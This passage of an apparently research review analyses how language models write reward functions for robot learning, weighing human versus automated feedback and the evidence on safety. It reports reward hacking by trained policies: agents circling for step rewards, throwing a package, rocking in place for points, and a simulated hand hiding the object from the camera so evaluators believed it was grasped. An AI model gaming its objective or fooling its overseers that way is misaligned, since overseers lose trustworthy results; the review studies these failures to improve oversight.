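As a result, the search dropped policy 5, and the prompt did not include its reward function. GPT-4o therefore built on the code behind policy 2, without any information about the better version.

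Losing policy 5 itself didn't matter for long, since the volunteer's choice in the next round scored higher, at 6.07. Measuring the effect of losing its code would require running the search again from that code. The session's best choice scored 6.98, well below the 8.39 that volunteers reached in their best experiment on this task. This gap is consistent with lasting harm from losing the code, but searches also vary a lot for other reasons.

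In the fourth round the volunteer again chose the second-best policy, with a score of 6.36 instead of 6.81. This mistake was easier to make because the gap was only 7%. As a search succeeds and its policies become more alike, people will find it harder to rank them. The winners of the third and fifth rounds differed by 2.5%, which someone who had missed a 31% difference was unlikely to notice.

People's choices are therefore probably most useful early on, when some of the robots are spinning on the spot. Once all the robots run well, the choices may be close to guesses. This could explain the tiny gain on Humanoid, but not why volunteers achieved two thirds of the simulated gain on Ant, where they also had to judge speed by eye.

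### A more human jump

The two remaining volunteers guided a search for a humanoid that would "jump like a real human". Most policies learned what Yu and colleagues call a leg-lift jump. The robot raises one leg, pushes off with the other, then lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. This jump would be a success under a score based only on height above the ground.

In the session that Yu and colleagues describe, the volunteer passed over the leg-lift jump in the first round and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs. That robot never left the ground, so a search that ranked policies by height would have discarded the attempt. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped.

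For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran five open-loop experiments with 36 reward functions each, and a volunteer picked the best of the resulting videos. Another 20 volunteers, nearly all graduate students, then watched the chosen video and the one from ICPL in random order. Seventeen preferred the ICPL jump. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer the ICPL jump is about 62% to 97%.

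This is better evidence than the 20-person comparison of Eureka's two runners, because both jumping robots came from the same instruction and so a better task description can't explain the result. But again, all 20 people judged a single pair of videos. Yu and colleagues describe the session as one that "successfully evolved a human-like jump", and it is unclear how many other sessions failed.

The code makes it less certain that the reward function was responsible for the two-legged jump. In each of the first five rounds it had the same four terms, which rewarded a rising torso, little sideways movement, little force on the feet, and leg joints near their neutral position. GPT-4o mostly adjusted how sensitive these terms were. The term for a rising torso was

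e^(h/T)

where h is how many metres the torso rises in one step, counted as zero when it falls, and T is a constant that GPT-4o lowered from 0.1 to 0.03 over six rounds. For a rise of 3 centimetres, this increased the reward from 1.35 to 2.72. A robot standing still gets 1 in either case, so jumping became much more worthwhile.

However, none of the terms compares the two legs, and the leg-joint term discourages the behaviour the volunteer wanted. According to its comment, it encourages "proper leg extension and contraction". In the fifth round it was e^(−m/0.02), where m is the average size of six knee and ankle angles in radians. A robot with all six angles at zero earns 1 point per step. If it bends both knees by 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees, m is 0.1 and the term falls to 0.007.

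The robot bent its legs anyway, presumably because a good jump earned more from the other terms. This code does not support Yu and colleagues' argument that the preferences moved the reward function towards a richer objective. The volunteer may instead have picked out two-legged jumps that some training runs happened to produce. Training several more policies with the final reward function would show whether the jump comes from the code or from the choice of video. Either way, the vote shows that people liked the resulting policy.

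### Driving, running and opening a door

Hazra and colleagues collected far more human judgements for REvolve, with ten evaluators per generation and GPT-4 Turbo as the reward writer. They also gave a version of Eureka the same kind of human feedback, so that the comparison would be between two ways of searching. A new group of evaluators then compared the best policies from each method, which produced these Elo ratings:

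| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | n/a | n/a |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve with human feedback scores 178 or 179 Elo points higher than the expert-written reward on every task. Under the Elo formula, this means an evaluator would prefer its policy about 74% of the time. Its lead over Eureka with human feedback is smaller, and an evaluator would prefer its policy 61% of the time for driving, 54% for the humanoid and 60% for the door.

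Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. When two policies have equal ratings, one comparison moves them 32 points apart. REvolve's 29-point lead over Eureka on the humanoid task could therefore result from a single comparison, and so could the human driver's 11-point lead over REvolve.

The effect of human feedback is more consistent. In all six comparisons, the version with human feedback had a higher rating than the version with automatic feedback, by 46 to 123 points. In the automatic versions, a hand-designed task score selects the reward functions, and GPT-4 Turbo receives training statistics instead of the evaluators' ticked boxes.

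Because people rated these policies, methods that select by human ratings should do well. But the human-guided versions also did better on the hand-designed task score, even though the automatic versions used that score for selection. Hazra and colleagues suggest that on the humanoid and door tasks the automatic feedback contained too little detail, since it covered only speed or the number of steps needed to succeed. This is plausible and would mean that the ticked boxes helped GPT-4 Turbo write better code. But with only two random seeds, the difference in task score could also be due to luck.

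For driving, Hazra and colleagues report how long the car kept going, which gives a rough measure of safety because a collision or speeding ends the episode. They used the best reward functions to train new policies in two unfamiliar simulated environments. One had a new landscape and similar traffic, and the other had more cars actively manoeuvring. The average number of steps was:

| Driver or reward | New landscape (maximum 1,500) | More traffic (maximum 1,000) |
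|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| REvolve | 1,146 | 135 |
| Eureka | 759 | 99 |
| Expert-written reward | 710 | 71 |

REvolve did best of the three reward functions in both environments. In heavier traffic, however, its car completed less than 14% of an episode on average before it crashed or drove too fast. The human driver finished every episode, but the hand-designed score hardly reflects this difference. It was 0.68 for REvolve and 0.75 for the human driver.

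The evaluators' ratings have a similar weakness because they came from the original environment and from videos of 30 to 40 seconds, which are long enough to show jerky steering but may miss an occasional crash. A rating close to a human driver's therefore means the car looks about as good in a short clip. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy's vision network sometimes missed oncoming cars, so the reward function may not be to blame for the failures in traffic. The step counts also don't separate collisions from speeding.

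All of these tests took place in simulators. Hazra and colleagues leave real-world use to future work.

### Rankings and remarks on a real robot

Clark and colleagues used a real robot, a small four-legged machine called Pupper. Their system fits the five numbers that define a gait to a person's ranking without showing GPT-4 the ranking, but one of their baselines sends people's comments back to GPT-4.

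In the first study, an expert defined the ideal gait for each of five moods, such as happy or scared, and a program ranked the candidates accordingly. Eleven people then watched videos of the results and preferred the fitted gaits to those from other methods 75.8% of the time.

People provided the rankings themselves in the second study. Each of the five participants described two behaviours, such as "playful" or "nervous", and ranked four candidates for each. They then ranked the final gaits from four methods and rated how well each one matched what they had in mind, on a scale from 1 to 7:

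| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's first proposal | 3.9 |
| GPT-4's proposal after further remarks | 4.2 |
| Ranking of four random gaits | 4.0 |
| Ranking of four gaits from GPT-4 | 5.5 |

The participants preferred the last method in 76.7% of comparisons with the other three. This is 23 of 30 comparisons, given five people, two behaviours each and three rival methods, and comparisons by the same person aren't independent. The whole study took about 20 minutes, compared with days for an ICPL experiment.

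This trial is unusual because the same people tried both remarks and rankings. Their remarks raised the rating by only 0.3, which is less than the reported uncertainty of either figure (about 0.6). Ranking GPT-4's candidates brought the rating to 5.5. Rankings helped only when GPT-4 had supplied reasonable candidates, since ranking random gaits worked no better than accepting GPT-4's first proposal.

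These results don't show that rankings are generally better than textual corrections. GPT-4 could only change five numbers here, so it couldn't respond to a remark by adding a new reward term, as it did for Eureka's running humanoid. Fitting five numbers to a ranking is also much easier than working out from a ranking how to rewrite a program.

### Would other people have made the same choices?

Few people guided the search in any trial except REvolve's. Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, had 250 people rate a robot's gestures, but used the ratings to fine-tune GPT-4.1's weights, and no language model wrote a reward function.

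Besides sample size, another problem is that one person's preferences steer an entire ICPL search, and the five-task trial doesn't show how much the result depends on that person. The trial's description doesn't make clear whether each volunteer repeated a single task five times or did every task once. In the first case, differences between people can't be separated from differences between tasks. In the second, the reported score for each task is the best volunteer's.

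The votes on finished policies give some idea of how often people disagree. With a split of 17 to 3, two judges picked at random from the 20 agree 73% of the time. For Eureka's two runners, where the split was 15 to 5, they agree 61% of the time. If the judges voted by coin toss, they would agree about half the time. The judges were also comparing a robot that someone had deliberately guided towards a natural movement with one that nobody had, so two candidates from the same round may be harder to tell apart.

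On the running task, a disagreement means at least one person misjudged the speed. More careful viewing, a fixed camera angle or a displayed speed could reduce such errors. On the jumping task, the three people who preferred the open-loop robot weren't wrong, and the search might have produced a different jump if one of them had guided it. REvolve averages over such differences by pooling ten evaluators, while Clark and colleagues avoid them by asking each person to judge a gait made for that person. To test this directly for ICPL, several people could guide separate searches from the same six starting policies and then each judge all the results.

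## Experiments that replace the person with a model

Volunteers who guide a search compare policies and, in some systems, describe what is wrong with them. Several teams have given these tasks to programs or other models, which helps show what a person adds. Many of the models these teams use to write reward functions are also newer than the versions of GPT-4 that produced most of the earlier results.

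### Ranking behaviour by success

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system built around GPT-4 that gets its comparisons from the simulator. CARD counts an attempt that completes the task as better than one that doesn't, so nobody has to watch the attempts. It uses these comparisons to check a revised reward function before training a policy with it.

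In CARD, GPT-4 first writes a single reward function, and the system trains a policy and stores some of its attempts. GPT-4 then receives a training record much like Eureka's automatic reflection, plus a step-by-step sample of the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards. After GPT-4 revises the code, CARD calculates the reward the new function would have given each stored attempt. If enough of the successes outscore the failures, CARD goes ahead with training. Otherwise it skips training and reports the share of successes that outscored the failures, with details of two attempts.

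The check compares average reward per step, because a success often ends the attempt early and a long failure could otherwise earn a higher total. But training maximises the total. Suppose a successful attempt lasts 50 steps and earns 1 point per step, while in a failed attempt a robot arm hovers near the goal for 200 steps and earns 0.6 points per step. The reward function passes the check because the success has the higher average, yet the failure earns 120 points in total and the success only 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the failure still earns more, 52 points to 39. CARD can therefore accept a reward function that trains the arm to hover.

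Sun and colleagues report that CARD matched or beat expert-written reward functions on 10 of 12 manipulation tasks while writing one new reward function per round, compared with Eureka's 16. For tasks like these, a success test can provide much of the information that a person's choices would, but it can't rank two successful attempts by how they look.

### Watching for faults

A robot can also succeed in a way nobody wanted. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, gave Eureka an instruction for a simulated humanoid: walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. With GPT-5 as the reward writer, Eureka produced a robot that threw the package to the goal. (This is a different team from the Lee and colleagues who studied robot gestures.)

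Their own system, the Reward Design Agent or RDA, has GPT-5 look at the behaviour as well as write the code. A round goes as follows:

1. GPT-5 works from a list of subtasks, which it has drawn up from the instruction, and writes four or eight reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy with each one and records three attempts per policy.
3. GPT-5 looks at images from each attempt next to the values of the reward components. It scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives its reasons.
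4. The system keeps the reward function whose policy has the highest average score.
5. GPT-5 rewords at most one subtask, then revises the code to correct the faults it described.

GPT-5 makes the choice that a volunteer makes in ICPL and writes the comment that a user writes in Text2Reward. It also receives the reward values, whereas in Eureka a person's comment replaces them.

In one round on the package task, the robot leaned its torso against the box instead of using its hands. GPT-5 described this and gave the hand subtask a score of 0.5. It then revised the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by the lower of two hand scores, so a robot with one hand at its side would earn almost nothing for pushing.

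The code calls these scores "contact", but they measure how close each hand is to the centre point of the box's rear face. A hand hovering 2 centimetres behind that point scores about 0.9, while a hand pressed against the box 20 centimetres to the side scores about 0.36. In the Eureka dialogue, too, a name overstated what the code did. RDA is more likely to catch the problem, because GPT-5 also looks at the next robot.

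Over five rounds on this task, RDA's alignment score, a rating of how well the behaviour follows the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The robot was already getting the box to the goal every time by the second round, so a search guided only by success would have had nothing left to improve. Eureka's alignment score was 0.28. The averages over all 16 tasks show the same pattern:

| | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, tabletop | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, humanoid |
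|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Human-written reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, numerical feedback was nearly as good as feedback based on watching the robot. On the humanoid tasks, which can be completed in many more ways, watching the robot made a large difference to how it behaved but not to whether it succeeded.

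Lee and colleagues also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on one task from each group. Adding video analysis raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised success to 1.0 but barely changed alignment. In the full system, GPT-5's scores also determine which reward function is kept, so the gain may come partly from choosing better reward functions and partly from describing their faults better.

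GPT-4.1 produced the alignment scores, and no people checked them. To reduce bias, the team chose a different model from the one that wrote the rewards, but two models from the same company may miss the same things. The scale is also uncertain. According to the paper, GPT-4.1 rated each video from 1 to 5 and the team divided the rating by 5, so the lowest possible score is 0.2, yet the paper reports 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task.

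Identifying a fault in a reward function doesn't guarantee that RDA can fix it. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball consistently discouraged the robot from trying to throw it, and RDA had difficulty resolving the conflict.

### What video models miss

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, also measured foot contacts, which provide a check on such ratings. In their system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reward functions and Gemini 3.1 Pro describes videos of the trained policies. The tasks include three gaits for a four-legged robot called Go2, such as a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together.

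Three other video models rated the final policies from 1 to 5 for posture and limb coordination. Separately, a program computed a gait score from the simulator's data. These are some of the results for the trot, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model:

| Method | Video models' rating | Gait score |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
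| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

LAPP learns a reward from a language model's preferences. Video models rated its robot nearly 4 out of 5 even though the robot's gait score was zero, and they gave Language to Rewards and ROOT nearly the same ratings. The gait score multiplies survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness, so a robot with well-timed feet can still score badly if it moves at the wrong speed. Even so, Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that video ratings alone can't establish that a gait is correct.

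In the prompt, the researchers tell Claude to trust the measurements over the video description when the two conflict, and warn that a robot may have failed within a few steps even if the description suggests otherwise.

The caution also applies to the main result, an average rating of 4.14 for ROOT against 3.56 for the strongest baseline, Language to Rewards. On another gait, the pace, Language to Rewards was rated 4.39 even though its gait score was only 13.7%.

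People favored ROOT less strongly. On three tasks, they compared its videos with those of the baselines without knowing which was which, and preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. People misjudge videos too, as the volunteer who chose the slower humanoid did, so their votes can't show for certain whether the feet moved correctly, but they are better evidence of whether a movement looks right to a person.

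### Keeping a record of failures

ROOT also keeps track of what has already gone wrong, which a person would do without being asked. For every attempt, including failed ones, it stores the code, the policy, the planned change, the training data, a description of the video and a short lesson.

Before each new attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays three roles. A proposer searches the record and suggests a change, a critic must find at least one overlooked attempt and one weakness in the proposal, and a strategist writes the final plan. The plan can start from any earlier reward function, whereas Eureka and ICPL always continue from the latest round's winner. The critic may also notice from the record that a term was dropped, which a person had to do in the dialogue about the running humanoid.

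Sadikoglu and colleagues removed the record, and then the video descriptions as well, on three of the tasks:

| Version | Average video rating | Average gait score |
|---|---|---|
| Full ROOT | 3.98 | 51.2% |
| No record | 2.80 | 10.7% |
| No record or video feedback | 1.84 | 1.9% |

These are large drops, but the reported variation comes from repeated runs of one selected policy, not from repeated searches. A few lucky or unlucky searches could therefore explain much of the difference. The experiment also didn't test the record without video, so it doesn't show how much video adds to the record. Tests of ICPL's own history used five searches per task and found no consistent benefit, although ICPL can't go back to an earlier reward function.

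### Does naming the fault repair it?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied what happens after a fault is identified. They mainly used small grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward functions.

Two kinds of failure recurred. In the first, called reward flooding, small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward function gave 0.02 points for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. In the second, Haiku's reward functions got the simulator wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. Rewards too small to have any effect were rarer.

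Simple rules replace the human observer. After a short training run, if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the prompt for the revision warns of reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the reward is too weak. To find out what the warnings add, the team varied the prompt on two tasks, with about ten runs each:

| What the prompt for the revision contains | Success, DoorKey | Success, KeyCorridor |
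|---|---|---|
| No revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Numerical results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and a general list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and the specific warning | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Another try with only the numbers helped little on DoorKey and did worse than no revision on KeyCorridor. The general list seems to account for much of the improvement, even though it is the same regardless of what went wrong. The specific warning added 10 and 16 points, but both differences could be due to chance. On DoorKey, nearly all of the difference comes from one run, which reached 1% without the warning and 100% with it.

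Wrong warnings about reward hacking can do harm. In three repeat runs on KeyCorridor, average success rose from 71% to 100% when the team switched off the rule that triggers these warnings. In two simulated running tasks, the rule fired every time because the simulator had no success signal and so recorded a success rate of zero. Haiku removed useful parts of the reward in response. A person watching the robot run would probably not have made that mistake.

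If a general list helps this much, it could go into the first prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting a full description of the simulator in the first prompt, then comparing each first attempt with its revised version. They used Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on both tasks. The code no longer misused the simulator's variables and actions. The effect of revision ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

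Revision may still help stronger models. The largest gain was Opus 5's on KeyCorridor, from 84.2% to 99.9%. Four of the ten runs improved and six stayed the same. With only four runs that differ, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, or 0.75 after the correction, so the experiment could not have confirmed the gain however large the four improvements were.

The results suggest that the most reusable human feedback should go in the first prompt. For example, someone had to recognise reward flooding as a common mistake only once.

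### Where people still stepped in

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) provides the best record of how often automatic systems need help. In its system, one language model writes a reward machine, which divides a task into stages and gives a reward when the agent moves from one stage to the next. Another model criticises the machine, and a person can take the critic's place in any round. GPT-4o wrote all the machines except those for XLand-MiniGrid, which various open models wrote.

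| Environment | What a person changed |
|---|---|
| DoorKey | Nothing, though a person checked the result |
| UnlockPickup | Asked for a missing case, in which the agent drops the key |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | Nothing |
| KeyCorridor | Asked for intermediate rewards, such as for entering a new room |
| Craftium, a game like Minecraft | Nothing |
| XLand-MiniGrid, 1,000 tasks | Nothing |
| Meta-World robot arm tasks | Rescaled the rewards for some events |

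If the machine omits the case where the agent drops the key, it stays at the stage for opening the door even though the agent no longer has the key. The corrected machine returns to the earlier stage and subtracts 0.1 points, which cancels the 0.1 points for picking up the key. The agent therefore can't collect points by repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it.

In Meta-World, the robot arm learned to grasp the object but not to move it to its destination. The person kept the same events and changed only their values. Ma and colleagues suggested the opposite division of labour, in which people choose what matters and the language model sets the numbers.

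The table does not give a single failure rate, because the thousand XLand-MiniGrid machines cannot all be counted as successes. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether those machines were correct. By its judgments, larger models produced correct machines much more reliably than smaller ones, so some machines were wrong, and nobody fixed them. In the experiment on learning several tasks at once, Creus Castanver and colleagues trained agents on at most ten of the thousand tasks. People examined six environments closely and made changes in three.

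### Finding faults and choosing goals

The most direct test of the value of a person's feedback would be to show the same videos to a person and a model, send each one's remarks to the same reward writer, and compare the results. The VIRAL system (Cuzin-Rambaud et al., 2025) is suited to this because its remarks can come from either a person or a video model, according to Sadikoglu and colleagues. However, they report no comparison of the two and did not include VIRAL among their baselines. CARD, RDA, ROOT, ARM-FM and the study of failed rewards don't include such a test either.

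The evidence that models can replace people is indirect. It is strongest for visible faults, such as a robot pushing a box with its torso, where GPT-5's descriptions led to behaviour that another model rated much higher. It is weaker for timing faults, which the video models in ROOT's evaluation apparently missed. Measurements can reveal these faults if someone knows what to measure.

In all of these systems, people had already decided what the agent should do, and often much more:

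| System | Reward writer | Source of feedback | What people had supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARD | GPT-4 | Success signal and training data | The task and the test for success |
| RDA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, from images and reward values | Instructions for the behaviour |
| ROOT | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and measurements | Descriptions of the gaits and some required reward terms |
| ARM-FM | GPT-4o or open models | A second model, sometimes a person | The tasks and several corrections |
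| Grid-world study by Wang and colleagues | Haiku 4.5, Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Fixed rules | The list of failures and the thresholds |

The humanoid benchmark came without written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them. Their instruction for moving a package to a goal includes the words "maintain contact". Without those words, throwing the package to the goal would have satisfied the instruction. ROOT's instructions for the trot and the pace specify which legs move together, and its prompt for those tasks requires a reward term for the timing of foot contacts.

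None of these experiments tested whether a model can infer what a person wants when the instruction is ambiguous. Two people who ask for a "playful" gait may have different movements in mind, and a model given only the instruction and the video cannot tell which movement each person wants.

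## Evidence on safety

A robot that misinterprets "playful" does little harm, but one that washes or lifts a patient could injure someone. In Eureka's abstract, Ma and colleagues state that human input can improve "the quality and the safety of the generated rewards". They don't define safety, and the claim could mean any of these things:

- The trained policies move more gently or fall less often in simulation.
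- Real robots that run these policies break, drop or hurt less.
- People have better oversight of what training optimises, because they can read and change the reward function.

A policy that looks steady in a simulator may fall over on a real floor, and a reward function can train a dangerous robot even if a person can read every line of it.

### Gentler behaviour in simulation

Eureka bases its safety claim on a running humanoid whose corrected gait most viewers preferred. The paper calls this gait safer and more stable, "as instructed by the human", but none of the four remarks from the human that Ma and colleagues published mentions safety or stability.

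The paper's main text does not report the number of falls or any force measurements. Both would have been easy to collect, because a fall ends an attempt in this simulator and the humanoid's state includes force sensor readings at every step.

The lower speed is some indirect evidence of improved safety. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a robot that runs 26% slower carries about 45% less energy into a collision. But nobody had asked for the robot to slow down, and a speed limit in the code would have had the same effect.

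*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a good reason to measure forces. For the paper, a team from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic built BIRD, a common test program for methods such as Eureka, and used Claude Opus 5 to write the reward functions. One of their benchmarks, Assistax, simulates care for patients. A policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms and, according to the team, enough to cause severe pain.

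Assistax also has a separate reward for what patients prefer, and the policy scored poorly on it. The simulator could therefore detect the problem, but the main reward, which guided the search, gave no incentive to avoid it. No person gave feedback during these searches, so the example shows the danger but does not test whether human feedback would remedy it. A person could tell the language model to limit the force, but only after noticing it, and force is hard to see in a video.

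### From the simulator to a real robot

The clearest hardware evidence comes from Go1, a small four-legged robot. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and an extended version of Eureka to train the robot in simulation to walk at 2 metres per second, then tested it on a 5-metre track.

A simulated robot can often raise its score by overloading its motors or moving unnaturally, so searching for the highest score tends to favour reward functions without safety terms. The team therefore added a safety instruction to the task description, telling GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with the torso level and about 0.34 metres high, smooth leg movements, and joints within their limits.

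Without the instruction, the policy reached 1.83 metres per second in simulation, but the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. With the instruction, the policy reached 1.70 metres per second in simulation, and the real robot walked at 1.21 metres per second on the track.

The reward functions help explain the difference. Without the instruction, GPT-4 wrote

e^(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25a − 0.25ω

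where v is the forward speed, a is the change in the action since the last step, and ω is the speed at which the body rotates. With the instruction, it wrote

e^(−|v − 2|) × e^(−5|h − 0.34|) × e^(−5g) × e^(−0.1a) × L

where h is the torso's height, g measures how far the body is from level, and L is 0 if any joint is beyond its limits and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second with its torso at 0.20 metres. The first formula has no term for height, so the low torso doesn't reduce the reward. In the second, the height factor is e^(−0.7), which cuts the reward by about half. Because the factors multiply, extra speed can't make up for the loss. In simulation, the policy trained without the instruction did make the robot move this way, dragging three feet and its hip along the ground.

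GPT-4 had penalised jerky actions and fast rotation without being asked, but this general caution was not enough. The instruction added knowledge of this particular robot. Its requests about height, tilt, joint limits and smooth actions match four of the twelve terms in the existing human-written reward for the task, so an engineer's experience still shaped the reward function, through a written instruction rather than code.

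This is good evidence that human input in the prompt can determine whether a robot walks or falls. But the team wrote the instruction before training, so the result doesn't show that watching a robot and correcting it works as well. The comparison also used only one final reward function per condition. The failure without the instruction was consistent across runs, but another search might have found a better reward function.

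Writing the instruction in advance means nobody has to run a bad policy on the robot to find out what to write.

A good reward function was still not sufficient. To prepare a policy for the real world, engineers often vary friction, weight, motor strength and other properties of the simulator during training. GPT-4 chose the ranges for this too. In the full method, the team first tested how far each property could change before an early policy failed, and GPT-4 picked ranges within those limits. These were the speeds on the real robot:

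| Reward function | Variation in the simulator | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4's ranges, within tested limits | 1.66 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4's ranges, without tested limits | 0.09 |
| Human-written | Ranges set by people | 1.32 |

The two figures for GPT-4's ranges are averages over 16 sets. Without the tested limits, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately triggered the protection that cuts power to the motors. The policies that averaged 1.66 were safe with the same reward function, so reviewing that function alone could not have shown whether a policy was safe.

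In DrEureka's other main test, a robot hand rotates a cube for 20 seconds, and the unwanted event is dropping the cube. Policies from the human-designed set-up never dropped it. DrEureka's policies held it for 16.3 seconds on average but turned it further, and the best one turned it nearly three times as far without dropping it. The prompt for this task also contained a safety instruction, but Ma and colleagues report no version without it.

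There is still no direct evidence that human feedback on generated reward code leads to fewer harmful events on real machines. *MimicAgent* (2026) reports policies that worked on real four-legged robots, but instead of writing reward functions, its language model writes example movements for the robot to imitate. The team chose this approach because they found generated reward functions brittle and often unfaithful to the instruction, particularly for unusual robots such as those with wheels on their legs. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) does use GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 to design rewards, but only in simulation. Clark and colleagues had people rank the gaits of a real robot, but they measured how well the gaits matched people's wishes, not how often the robot fell.

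### Reading and testing the code

The case for better oversight is stronger in principle, because a person can read a reward function written as code before any robot moves, and can fix a wrong sign by changing one character. Standard RLHF uses a neural reward model, which people can test on examples but can't read as a list of rules or correct one rule at a time. The backward penalties and wrong variables in the published dialogues are all visible in the code.

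Sometimes the code's form even guarantees that a bonus won't change which behaviour is best. Let Φ(s) be a number that says how close the agent is to its goal in state s. If moving from s to the next state s′ earns a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

then the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it. With γ = 1, an agent that approaches a door and returns to its starting point gains and loses the same amount, so it can't collect points by walking in circles. A fixed bonus for every forward step has no such protection. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward functions in their experiments didn't have to take this form and so carry no such guarantee. A reviewer could require it, although the guarantee covers only the bonus and is no help if the underlying goal is wrong.

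Code can also be easier to review if the language model has less freedom. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, language models propose rules about how the robot should move over time but leave the numbers blank. The method then uses recordings of expert movement to fill in the numbers and remove rules that the experts regularly break. The reward measures how well the robot satisfies the remaining rules.

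*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) shows how to test reward functions with data from a real robot at little risk. People steered the robot by remote control, and the researchers calculated the reward each generated function would have given to successful and failed attempts. Functions that a language model wrote at the first try scored a success higher than a failure about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 96.5% with the paper's own method, which gives the model extra guidance.

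Such a test can reject a bad reward function before training, but passing it is weaker evidence that the function is good. The test covers only recorded movements, and a policy in training will try many others. It also compares the average reward per step, so a function that rewards a robot for hovering near its goal indefinitely could pass it, as it could pass the check in CARD.

The main argument against relying on readable code is that people misread it. For the cube task, DrEureka's safety instruction specified a rotation speed of about 0.25 radians per second but allowed faster rotation. According to a note in the paper, the policy is "not explicitly rewarded for rotating faster than this". Yet the printed reward function gives 0.25 points at that speed, 0.47 at twice the speed and 0.78 at four times the speed. The note may refer to the task score, which stops rising at 0.25. The code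 also sets a weight for an "angular velocity penalty" but never uses it, so someone skimming the code could easily think it discourages fast rotation.

Even code that a reader understands can reward the wrong behaviour. HumanoidBench, one of the benchmarks in BIRD, includes reward functions for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two simple scripted policies that score well on them, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. The functions are easy to read, but to foresee the problem a reader would have to imagine every movement that might earn a high reward, which is much harder than checking that each line matches its comment.

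Comparing generated functions with a trusted reward function doesn't solve this either. The BIRD team measured how far generated functions were from the benchmarks' own, on a scale where 0 means both functions make the same policies optimal. This distance was almost uncorrelated with the scores of the trained policies (−0.08 on robot arm tasks and 0.08 on simpler movement tasks). Reviewers who approve only familiar-looking code would therefore reject many functions that work and gain little assurance about the ones they approve.

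### What a video can hide

A different problem is that people who judge only videos can mistake failure for success. OpenAI encountered this in its early work on RLHF, when people judged clips of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved, the reward model learned to predict their approval, and training reinforced the behavior.

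Reward code offers some protection from this. It usually calculates the reward from simulator variables, such as the distance between the fingers and the object, which don't depend on the camera. The policy therefore isn't trained directly on how its behaviour looks.

A person can still select a reward function because of how the resulting behaviour looks. Suppose one of six policies holds the object clumsily while another only hovers the hand in front of it. In a system like ICPL, the person may choose the hovering hand if it looks better, and its code then becomes the good example. The training record might show that the fingers never came within 10 centimetres of the object, but the person never sees that record, and the language model is unlikely to reject the choice.

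The BIRD team tested how well people judge such videos. Two of the authors rated whether the robot had completed its task, and the team compared their ratings with the benchmark scores:

| Tasks | Correlation between ratings and scores |
|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple robots) | 0.57 |
| Assistax (patient care) | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 |

The weak result for patient care fits the itch example, since success in patient care depends partly on contact forces. On HumanoidBench, the problem may lie more with the scores than with the raters, because rocking in place can earn a high score. There were only two raters, both also authors, which is too few for precise estimates.

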